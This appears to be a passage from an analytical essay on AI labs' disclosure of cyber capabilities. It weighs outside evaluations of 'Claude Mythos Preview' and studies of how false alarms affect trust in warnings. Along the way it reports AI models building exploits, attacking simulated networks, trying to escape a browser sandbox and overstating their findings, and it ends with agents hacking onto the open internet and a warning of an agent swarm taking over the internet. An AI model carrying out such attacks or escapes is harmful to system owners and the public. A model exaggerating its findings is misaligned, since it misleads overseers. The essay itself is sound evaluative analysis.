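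This result is awkward for anyone who hopes mathematics can replace trust. If Google had published the circuit, an expert who saw an impossible claim could have looked for the error in the design. A zero-knowledge proof hides the design, so outsiders have to rely on the checking software, which has bugs like any other software. But that software was open to inspection, so Trail of Bits could find bugs in it. If Google had only asserted its result, Trail of Bits would have had less to check.

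An AI lab could in principle use the same method to prove that it holds an input that makes version 4.2 of a program misbehave in a stated way. This would be much stronger evidence than a hash commitment, since an empty file would not pass. But it would have a drawback that Google's proof lacked, because the statement would identify the program and the effect, and CERT/CC warns that a skilled person can rediscover a flaw from a hint of that kind. A lab might instead prove that it has working exploits for at least 50 programs on a public list of 1,000, without saying which. Even then, the proof couldn't show that the model had written the exploits on its own, or how much they had cost.

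### Telling some defenders first

Another option is to show the evidence only to people who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a system for reporting dual-use capabilities, which people can use for good or harm. A developer or anyone else who finds a worrying capability in a model would report it to a clearing house that works with the US government. The clearing house would assess the report and pass serious ones to the agencies and companies that can prepare a defence, to give them as much time as possible. Some reporting would be voluntary and some could be compulsory.

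The system is modelled on what CERT/CC does for individual flaws. Its great advantage over a public announcement is that the clearing house can examine evidence that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had called for something narrower, a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and their remedies. That could make the models safer, but it would not reach the people who run servers.

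Landolt and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for giving defenders a head start, although it concerns early access to a model rather than a warning about one. In their game, a lab decides when to release a model, and then an attacker and a defender race over a handful of flaws. The attacker only needs a working exploit, while the defender has to find a flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for customers to install it. Giving both sides the new model at once did not help the defender and could leave it worse off, because the attacker still had fewer steps to complete. Withholding the model from both left their positions unchanged, but the defender did better when it got the model first.

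The game assumes that the attacker stays a generation behind until the lab releases the model to everyone, but a rival's equivalent model or a stolen copy would end the defender's advantage early. It also assumes a single defender, when in reality there are a great many and the lab chooses which of them go first. The game therefore can't show whether a hospital outside the chosen group gains from the arrangement or merely waits longer for help. A panel of language models, standing in for human experts, estimated the strengths of the two sides, although the result held across the range of their estimates.

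The objections to unequal access start from that choice. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* points out that in Project Glasswing one company finds the flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who may use the model. Governments heard about Mythos Preview informally, because no law required Anthropic to notify them. On launch day the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman met the heads of large Wall Street banks to explain the danger, but most other organisations at risk had no such meeting.

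Financial regulators pressed in private for the partners' findings to be shared more widely, because the programme left out most of the authorities that supervise banks, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. In May, more than a month after the launch, Anthropic revised its terms so that partners could share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, within the usual norms of responsible disclosure (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic could have written those terms at the start, since regulators' need for such findings was not hard to foresee.

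How much exclusion hurts depends on what the insiders learn. When a partner finds a flaw in widely used free software, its patch protects outsiders too, as Amazon's work on Linux did in 2017, but when a bank uses the model on its own systems, only the bank benefits. Everyone benefits from knowing that the danger exists, and a general statement carries little risk, so there is little reason to tell a few companies first. The case for secrecy is strongest for the details of unpatched flaws, but even those should be shared with whoever has to test the patches, as Thune and Walden argued.

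Private warnings also tend to become public early. The processor flaws came out about a week ahead of schedule, Heartbleed's embargo collapsed before the Finnish centre could warn anyone else, and, according to Digital Watch, the leak of Anthropic's draft post made the company bring forward the announcement of Mythos Preview. A lab that starts with a private warning therefore needs its public warning finished on the first day, as Codenomicon had its questions and answers ready for heartbleed.com.

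O'Brien and colleagues' proposal would also need a clearing house with the staff to judge what labs send it. In the United States, the obvious candidate is CAISI, which still had no permanent leader in November 2026.

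## What outside tests of Mythos Preview found

No clearing house existed to examine Anthropic's secret evidence, so outsiders tested its claims however they could. Some had access to Mythos Preview, and others gave the flaws it had found to models already on the market. Their results seemed to conflict in April and May, and nobody reconciled them until June.

Much of the conflict came from two skills that Anthropic had announced together, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Heartbleed was easy to exploit because one malformed message was enough. Exploiting a flaw in a modern browser is much harder, since the flaw may only crash the program, and an attacker has to turn that crash into control of the program while getting past several defences.

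### Small models and the showcase flaws

Aisle, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, published a test within two days of the launch. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company gave the vulnerable code for flaws in Anthropic's announcement to eight small, cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw in a single query. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview's input. The OpenBSD flaw, which involves subtle arithmetic, was much harder. One model reconstructed the whole problem and another reconstructed most of it, but a model that had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw called the OpenBSD code robust.

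These tasks were easier than Anthropic's. Mythos Preview had searched whole projects, whereas Aisle picked out the relevant function and told the models where its data came from. Aisle also asked the models only to describe how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, not to build a working attack. None of the models thought of the method Mythos Preview had used for the hardest step. Fort acknowledged all of this in the post.

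A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Aisle repeated the check with six models, three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. At those rates, a team that scanned 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, would get one correct warning and about 666 false ones. The real number of false warnings would probably be lower, because repaired code looks more like flawed code than ordinary code does.

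Public discussion left out most of these conditions. Readers of a forum post titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Aisle had isolated the code, and one compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* considered the argument that only the few organisations able to train frontier models need to worry about such capabilities, and concluded that Aisle's research "demolishes that argument entirely". The research supports the much smaller claim that cheap models can recognise some serious flaws once somebody has pointed them to the right code.

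Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested whether public models could find the flaws when given the whole file, a step that Aisle had skipped. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April, it ran five models eight times on each file. The models named the right function as their main finding in only three of the 80 runs. When Semgrep gave them just the vulnerable function, the three leading American models in the test (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, but Gemini still missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs.

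Vidoc Security reached the opposite conclusion the same month in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, which used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Its workflow split the code into chunks for the models to review. Both companies could be right if the main difficulty is directing a model to one small piece of code after another, which an ordinary program can do inexpensively. In that case, neither defenders nor attackers needed to wait for Mythos Preview to start looking for vulnerabilities.

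### A simulated company network

The UK's AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results in April. It used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

Such exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It did not finish a second simulation, of an industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the test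 gives little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

The simulation was easier to attack than many real networks. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI advised organisations to install updates regularly, restrict access and keep thorough logs.

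For many defenders this was the most useful early result. A small company with an old network and nobody watching the alarms could see that the simulation resembled its own situation. AISI's recommended measures were also cheap, so the company did not need to wait for further tests before adopting them.

### 271 flaws in Firefox and one in curl

On 21 April Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities its team had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the best human security researchers, but had not seen it find any flaw that they couldn't have found. Schneier, who had called the launch a PR play, described 271 as "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

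Two weeks later Mozilla gave the details in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It had rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It also made 12 of the bug reports public, months earlier than usual, so that others could judge their quality. One described a flaw that was 20 years old. Outsiders who counted CVEs would have badly underestimated the work, because Mozilla groups internally found flaws together and listed 316 of them in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers.

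Mozilla's engineers assign a high rating when a test produces a dangerous kind of crash, on the assumption that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. They rarely build the exploit to check, so a high rating did not mean that Mozilla had a working attack. According to Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that an earlier design change had closed, which is good evidence that general defences still work against a capable model.

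Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in each of February and March. Besides changing models, the team had since February built a system that assigned the model a file, let it write and run tests, and discarded reports it couldn't reproduce. That system had already found many flaws with Opus 4.6. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin infers from the monthly totals that both the system and the new model made a large difference. That seems likely, but Mozilla published no costs and ran no comparison at equal effort, so it is unclear how many of the 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview would also have been found if Mozilla had kept running Opus 4.6.

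The result was very different for curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on more than 20 billion devices and installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone else ran the scan and sent him the report on 6 May. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false positives describing behaviour already mentioned in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI's later summary counted all four as false positives.

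The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any mistakes among those. But over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than those tools did, and concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

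Stenberg qualified this more carefully than many people who quoted him. He noted that earlier tools had already found the easy bugs, that he was judging only one project, and that the model might do better elsewhere. He also wrote that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws, and that projects that don't use them give attackers time to find those flaws first. His post therefore gave defenders good grounds to doubt that this model was special, but they still had little reason to relax.

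Later discoveries weaken the common defence of Mythos Preview that curl was too clean for any tool to find much. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them significant enough to bring the release forward. By November the project had confirmed 81 for the year. Some of these were confirmed before May or may lie in newer code, but probably not all. The May scan therefore probably missed flaws, either because the model couldn't detect them or because one scan by one person was a small effort next to Mozilla's.

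### Websites, reruns and a newer version

The day after Stenberg's post, XBOW, a company that tests the security of live websites, published *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), which describes tests on open-source web applications with known flaws. XBOW counted a success only when the system found a flaw and demonstrated a way to exploit it. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code.

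XBOW was less impressed by Mythos Preview's judgement. The model tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. When asked whether a script was safe to run against a customer's site, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Ziegler also found that, at a given budget, a longer run of GPT-5.5 was often better value than a short run of Mythos Preview. An attacker with limited money could make the same choice, so the price of Mythos Preview alone would not have kept defenders safe.

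Also in May, AISI retested Mythos Preview, using a newer version. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten. That gap is not strong evidence by itself that Mythos Preview is better at the attack, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

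David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled version of the experiments by Aisle and Semgrep. They chose six flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg that Anthropic had credited to Mythos Preview, or that public evidence strongly linked to it. They gave each model the file containing the flaw, with tools for reading the code but no patch or description. Each of three models tried each flaw three times, for 54 attempts in total. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in five of its 18 attempts, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and Kimi K2 in none. No model found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

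The models rarely found nothing. They usually settled on other suspicious code in the same file early in their search, and David and Gervais argue that choosing among such candidates is the hard part.

David and Gervais's experiment has two weaknesses as a test of Anthropic's claim. The identifier they give for Claude Opus 4.7 belongs to Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, so the comparison probably understates what Anthropic's public models could do. The larger weakness is the small number of attempts. A model that finds a flaw in 1% of runs has about a 3% chance of finding it in three runs, but will almost certainly find it in a thousand, which is roughly how many runs Anthropic made on OpenBSD. They didn't test Mythos Preview, and they acknowledge that public evidence can't separate its ability from the size of Anthropic's search.

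### Measuring exploits

Better evidence on exploiting flaws came on 22 May, when Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic published results on two new benchmarks developed mainly by university researchers. ExploitBench consists of 41 repaired flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build an attack. Across two versions of the test combined, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any flaw under the same conditions, although one model did so for two flaws with a proprietary set-up.

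ExploitBench left V8's own sandbox on, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic had tested Firefox's engine without its usual protection. But full control of the process is roughly the same as taking over one browser tab, so an attacker would still need more flaws to take over the computer.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, Linux and other programs, and its main test turns off several defences. With up to two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The benchmark's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow such an attack, so Mythos Preview's success rate on those would be 25–29%.

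Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. For ExploitBench, a program scored every attempt, and Anthropic gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified them. This is weaker evidence than a test by an outsider with direct access to the model, but Anthropic could not have chosen the flaws to suit its model, and to misreport the results it would have had to deceive specialists who were reading the transcripts.

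On 11 June Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them on exploitation, into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview reached its score seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 would predict, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is quite uncertain, but even three months is a real jump for a single release.

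Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of high and critical CVEs was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the model's release, but also with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic and a similar programme at OpenAI. More searching with older models might have produced much of it. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves reviewers time.

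Its review also collected what Anthropic's partners had reported by then. Two of them, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, said that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity flaws into a serious attack. A team that ranks flaws one at a time by CVSS score could miss that danger, as with Badlock.

### Why capable people disagreed

Sceptics who said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 and supporters who said it was far ahead could both cite genuine measurements, because some of them were discussing different versions of the model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version, whose hacking ability was very close to GPT-5.5's, from the stronger version that Glasswing participants received in April. Several of the first benchmark results came from the early version, and AISI's April and May results also came from two different versions.

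Several popular benchmarks were also too easy to show how far apart Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are. The two models scored almost the same on CyberGym, and Epoch AI suspects that flaws in the questions left them little room to improve. AISI had the same problem with its shorter exercises. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six in every run and the sixth once AISI removed a limit on tokens.

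Confusing finding flaws with exploiting them probably did the most damage. Aisle measured whether models recognise a flaw and Stenberg judged a list of flaws, but neither tested complete attacks, which were Anthropic's main worry. Semgrep's *Mythos* also identifies building exploits as the model's biggest advance. Results depend heavily on the choice of test. Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model on ExploitBench, but it completed 29.2% of Irregular's long attack scenarios, barely more than the 26% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.5.

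XBOW seemed to find the reverse, that the model was strongest at reading source code and weaker at confirming exploits. But "exploit" means something different in XBOW's work. To attack a website, the model has to interact with the live site to discover how its owner configured it. The V8 attacks depend instead on precise control of a program's memory, so a model that is good at one kind of attack may not be good at the other.

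The companies' interests may also have shaped their conclusions. Aisle concluded that the system around the model matters most, Semgrep recommended filtering code with conventional tools first, and XBOW stressed access to the live site. Each sells what it recommended. Their measurements can still be right, and they published enough detail for readers to see where the conclusions went beyond the data.

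### Which claims held up

Outside tests have given the most support to Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws. Independent researchers designed the benchmarks, the model beat earlier ones by large margins, and XBOW's tests of websites also supported the claim. Mozilla's results support the claim that the model could find old flaws in heavily tested software.

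The claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities is harder to judge. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that by 22 May, six weeks after the launch, the model had produced 23,019 candidates in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, still short of "thousands". By November the firms had confirmed about 6,000 findings from Anthropic's models, which makes "thousands" a fair description of the number of real flaws, but that total does not show how many were serious.

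curl shows how much depends on who decides. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent Stenberg's team 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that 41 of them, or 91%, identified real problems, close to the share that the outside firms had confirmed. But his team accepted only five, or 11%, as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and considered the other 36 ordinary bugs. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts, and Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so the 11% may not apply to other projects. Still, a review firm that confirms a flaw and a maintainer who has to decide whether to warn users can be answering quite different questions.

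No outside test has shown a comparable improvement in finding flaws for the same money. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* later tested for one kind of flaw, in which a website lets a user open other people's records, and ranked Mythos 15th of 17 raw configurations by the share of known flaws it found. But Mythos was running in an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others, so the ranking is weak evidence about the model.

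Logan Graham's forecast that other companies would need six to 18 months to catch up overestimated the time needed for attacks on simple networks. By May, GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack as often as Mythos Preview had in April. The forecast was more accurate for exploits, where Mythos Preview kept a clear lead into June.

Some claims remain unresolved. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so its results don't show how the model would do against a company that notices intruders. David and Gervais had to leave out the most dramatic findings, including those in closed-source browsers and the exploits for which Anthropic had published only hashes, because outsiders couldn't inspect them. Wiblin, who had described Mythos Preview in April as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", withdrew the phrase because finding serious flaws in a system doesn't prove that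 the model can combine enough of them to get in. He still thought AI had become important enough to security to demand a major response.

### How long the answers took

AISI's findings on weakly protected networks came out in the month of the launch, and Mozilla's evidence about finding flaws followed two weeks after the launch. Good measurements of exploiting flaws took 45 days to appear, and Epoch AI's analysis, which explained why the earlier results had seemed to conflict, took 65. Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, two days before that analysis. By comparison, AMD confirmed the CTS Labs flaws within eight days, but it only had to establish whether 13 particular flaws existed.

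Some of the delay was avoidable. Anthropic invited XBOW to test the model about a month before the launch, but XBOW couldn't publish its findings until 12 May, five weeks after the launch. During those weeks, people who had used the model couldn't publish everything they knew, while Aisle and Semgrep, which hadn't announced any access to it, published tests of other models. If Anthropic had released XBOW's evaluation on launch day, defenders would have learned then that the model was much better than its predecessor at finding flaws in web applications, but that it was expensive and sometimes exaggerated its findings.

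## Do overstated warnings weaken later ones?

Before anyone had tested Mythos Preview, some people doubted Anthropic's account of it because of earlier warnings from AI labs. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who accused the company of scare tactics, also brought up the boy who cried wolf. The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, is a weaker response to warnings after earlier ones proved false or overstated.

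If overstated warnings greatly weaken later ones, that is a strong argument against dramatic announcements. A lab that exaggerates what one model can do would get attention now, but defenders would be less likely to listen when a more dangerous model appears. They might also listen less to other labs, since they may not judge each company separately. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can compare thousands of warnings with what happened next.

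### False, overstated and averted

The claim that overstated warnings weaken later ones means that people respond less to a warning than they would have to the same warning, with the same evidence, if earlier ones had come true. It doesn't cover a team that ignores an advisory for lack of time because Microsoft published 974 others that month.

A false alarm warns of a danger that wasn't there, such as a tornado warning without a tornado. An overstated warning makes a real danger sound worse than it is, as SerNet's warning about Badlock did. An effective warning can look like a false alarm when people's precautions prevent the harm.

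A forecaster can also be right about a hazard and wrong about its effects. In June 2026 Wellington, New Zealand, declared an emergency over a forecast of huge waves, and hundreds of people left their homes. The damage was limited, and journalists asked whether the city had overreacted. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) points out that the waves did come, and one buoy measured a wave of about 10 metres. Flooding also depends on the tide and the shape of the seabed, which are harder to model. A lab could similarly be right about what its model can do and wrong about how soon attackers will do it.

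Defenders can reasonably trust a lab somewhat less after a false alarm. Suppose a defender thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. Either kind would announce every true claim, but a careful lab would announce 10% of false claims and a careless lab 80%. If the defender initially gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, the lab's announcement raises that to about 69%. If the claim then proves false, the defender should think the lab is about 89% likely to be careless, and its next announcement will raise a 50% chance to only about 58%.

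That drop would not change the decision to take a cheap precaution like the $50,000 one considered earlier. It would rule out a $300,000 precaution against a $500,000 loss, which pays off only if the loss is more than 60% likely. The cry-wolf effect should therefore most discourage the expensive, general measures recommended in capability disclosures. The same drop would occur if the lab had been right and the defender mistook an averted harm for a false alarm.

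### Tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. If people learn to ignore them, tornadoes should kill more people in places where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for other influences on casualties, they found that expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher when an area's false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas.

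Simmons and Sutter's tornado study is the strongest evidence for the cry-wolf effect because it measures deaths, but it doesn't show how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the model missed. The study is a poor argument for withholding warnings, because it found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, so forecasters couldn't save lives just by accepting more of one to reduce the other. By 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning anyway.

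Surveys of what people did have given mixed results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by phone within about a month of 17 severe weather events. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. But people had little idea what the ratio was. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true ratio was above 50% in most of these places. Their own estimates didn't predict whether they acted. It is hard to see how false alarms that people didn't notice could have made them complacent, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

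In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found that a county's actual false alarm ratio for tornado warnings didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. But the county ratios varied little. The average was about 87%, and for roughly 30% of participants it was 100%, meaning that no warning in five years had preceded an observed tornado. If people start to ignore warnings at much lower ratios, a survey of these counties would miss the effect.

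Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, questioned whether people who don't shelter from tornadoes are complacent. They interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat and thought about what to do, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The sample is small and includes only survivors, but the finding suggests that inaction may not mean disbelief. A security team that does nothing after a lab's warning may believe it but lack the money to respond or the authority to take a server offline.

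People who have lived through false alarms may also delay their response to the next warning rather than ignore it. After several false alarms from the emergency siren in Carnation, Washington, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting could be fatal in a flood, but for a cyber defender with months to act, it is sensible to check a claim before spending money, provided there is a way to check it.

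### Sixty nights of road salt

The tornado studies can't isolate the effect of false alarms because the places they compare also differ in other ways. LeClerc (2014) could isolate it in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* because he controlled how many false alarms each participant received. The participants, mostly psychology students, played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night they could salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

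Most participants had a computer aid that recommended whether to salt. LeClerc set it to recommend salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing. At these thresholds, 68%, 64%, 60% and 53% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. Half of the people with the aid also saw the chance of freezing. LeClerc excluded people who seemed not to take the task seriously or who salted every night, and analysed the other 354. He measured compliance by comparing how often people followed the advice with how often people without the aid happened to make the same choice. A score of 1.00 meant that the advice had no influence.

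Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% had no significant effect on compliance (1.11 and 1.10). Adding the probability to the 64% version raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night from about $1,050 to $991. Perfect use of the advice would have cost $920. The aid with the fewest false alarms earned slightly more trust than the others but had no influence on decisions. It did not advise salting on many nights when salting was worthwhile, and people apparently noticed. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), concluded that very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions.

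Two of LeClerc's other experiments are relevant to what a lab should publish. When participants saw a run of poor forecasts before good ones, their trust didn't recover, though those shown probabilities kept more of it. Explaining how the aid worked did not increase trust. Participants wanted the probabilities, which they could compare with their own tolerance for risk.

A lab could act on this by attaching a probability and a date to its predictions. Logan Graham's forecast that rivals would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months gave a time range but no probability. The students' probabilities were reliable because they came from real weather data, but nobody knows whether a lab's would be. A lab could only show that its probabilities were reliable by making many forecasts and publishing the results.

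### OpenSSL's critical flaw

The developers of OpenSSL, the encryption library where Heartbleed was found, issued an overstated warning on 25 October 2022, when they announced that version 3.0.7 would fix a critical flaw a week later. Security companies expected the library's first critical flaw in six years, according to Synack's *OpenSSL vulnerabilities are closer to heartburn than Heartbleed*. The release on 1 November fixed two flaws, neither of them critical.

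OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022) explains why the project lowered the rating of the worse flaw from critical to high on the day of release. The project calls a flaw critical if attackers could probably use it to run their own code in common situations. This flaw let an attacker write four bytes too many into memory, which can have that result. In the week before release, organisations that had received the details tested it and found that on some versions of Linux the four bytes landed in unused space and did nothing. Many modern systems also have protections that would turn the attack into a crash. The developers still urged people to update soon.

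The overstatement led the makers of Fedora, a version of Linux, to postpone a release until mid-November, according to Phoronix's *OpenSSL Outlines Two High Severity Vulnerabilities*. The blogger Xe Iaso told readers how to rebuild their web servers with an older OpenSSL, then discovered that the system in question had never been vulnerable. In *OpenSSL gave everyone alarm fatigue*, Iaso apologised to any readers who had worried needlessly, and feared that the week had trained people not to take the word "critical" seriously.

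Iaso's fear that an overstated warning would weaken later ones is plausible, but Iaso wrote on the day of the release, before anyone could have observed the effect. OpenSSL's developers also took steps that should have limited the damage. They used a rating with a published definition, let others test it, and corrected it within a week, giving their reasons. They also hadn't given the flaw a name or logo and weren't selling a remedy. SerNet's Badlock warning had none of these safeguards, though the details were eventually published. Researchers don't appear to have compared how quickly administrators installed OpenSSL's urgent fixes before and after the episode, although patching records could show any difference.

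### GPT-2 and the espionage report

AI labs got their reputation for false alarms in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest, saying that people might use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

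Critics have used GPT-2 as an example of a lab calling a harmless product too dangerous to release. The example is fair up to a point, because GPT-2's writing looks clumsy today and the full release caused no visible disaster. But OpenAI had described possible misuse and presented the staged release as an experiment, while many headlines reported the danger as certain. People have since misused better models in all the ways OpenAI listed. OpenAI's warning was probably an early one about a real danger, overstated for that model. Defenders who know GPT-2 only from the headlines will count it as a false alarm, and a lab's next warning will have to overcome that impression.

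Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. When Anthropic began selling a guarded version after two months, Marcus said that "the world has not ended" and reminded readers that he had told them not to panic. Two quiet months are weak evidence for or against the warnings, because only selected organisations had the model and Graham had not expected rivals to match it so soon.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them, and that the AI had done 80–90% of the work. Security researchers raised a different objection to this report, that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders can search for in their own records. Without them, a company could not find out whether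 the group had broken into its systems.

Anthropic said that it had closed the accounts, notified the organisations affected and worked with the authorities, so the people most in need of the details may have received them privately. It also wrote that the attackers had relied mainly on ordinary, freely available tools, which would leave few distinctive traces. But even a short list of those traces would have given other defenders something to check. The day after publication, Anthropic openly corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake had greatly exaggerated how far the attack exceeded human speed.

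None of this shows that the report was a false alarm, but outsiders couldn't classify it as one or as anything else. Testing eventually corrects an overstated severity score, as it did OpenSSL's, but when a report can't be checked, believers and doubters keep their original opinions and bring them to the next report.

Sacks's remark shows how people use a lab's record, but he spoke for an administration at odds with Anthropic, and the remark isn't evidence that defenders stopped listening. Eaves and colleagues describe a similar case from April 2026, when several councils in New Zealand declared emergencies before a cyclone and one mayor refused, suggesting the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. They call this "institutional trust fatigue". A lab could give accurate warnings for years and still lose some audiences this way.

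### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 several security experts argued that the labs were exaggerating again. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently hacked their way onto the open internet, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports his objection that Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the swarm would keep control of the machines or how it would escape the police.

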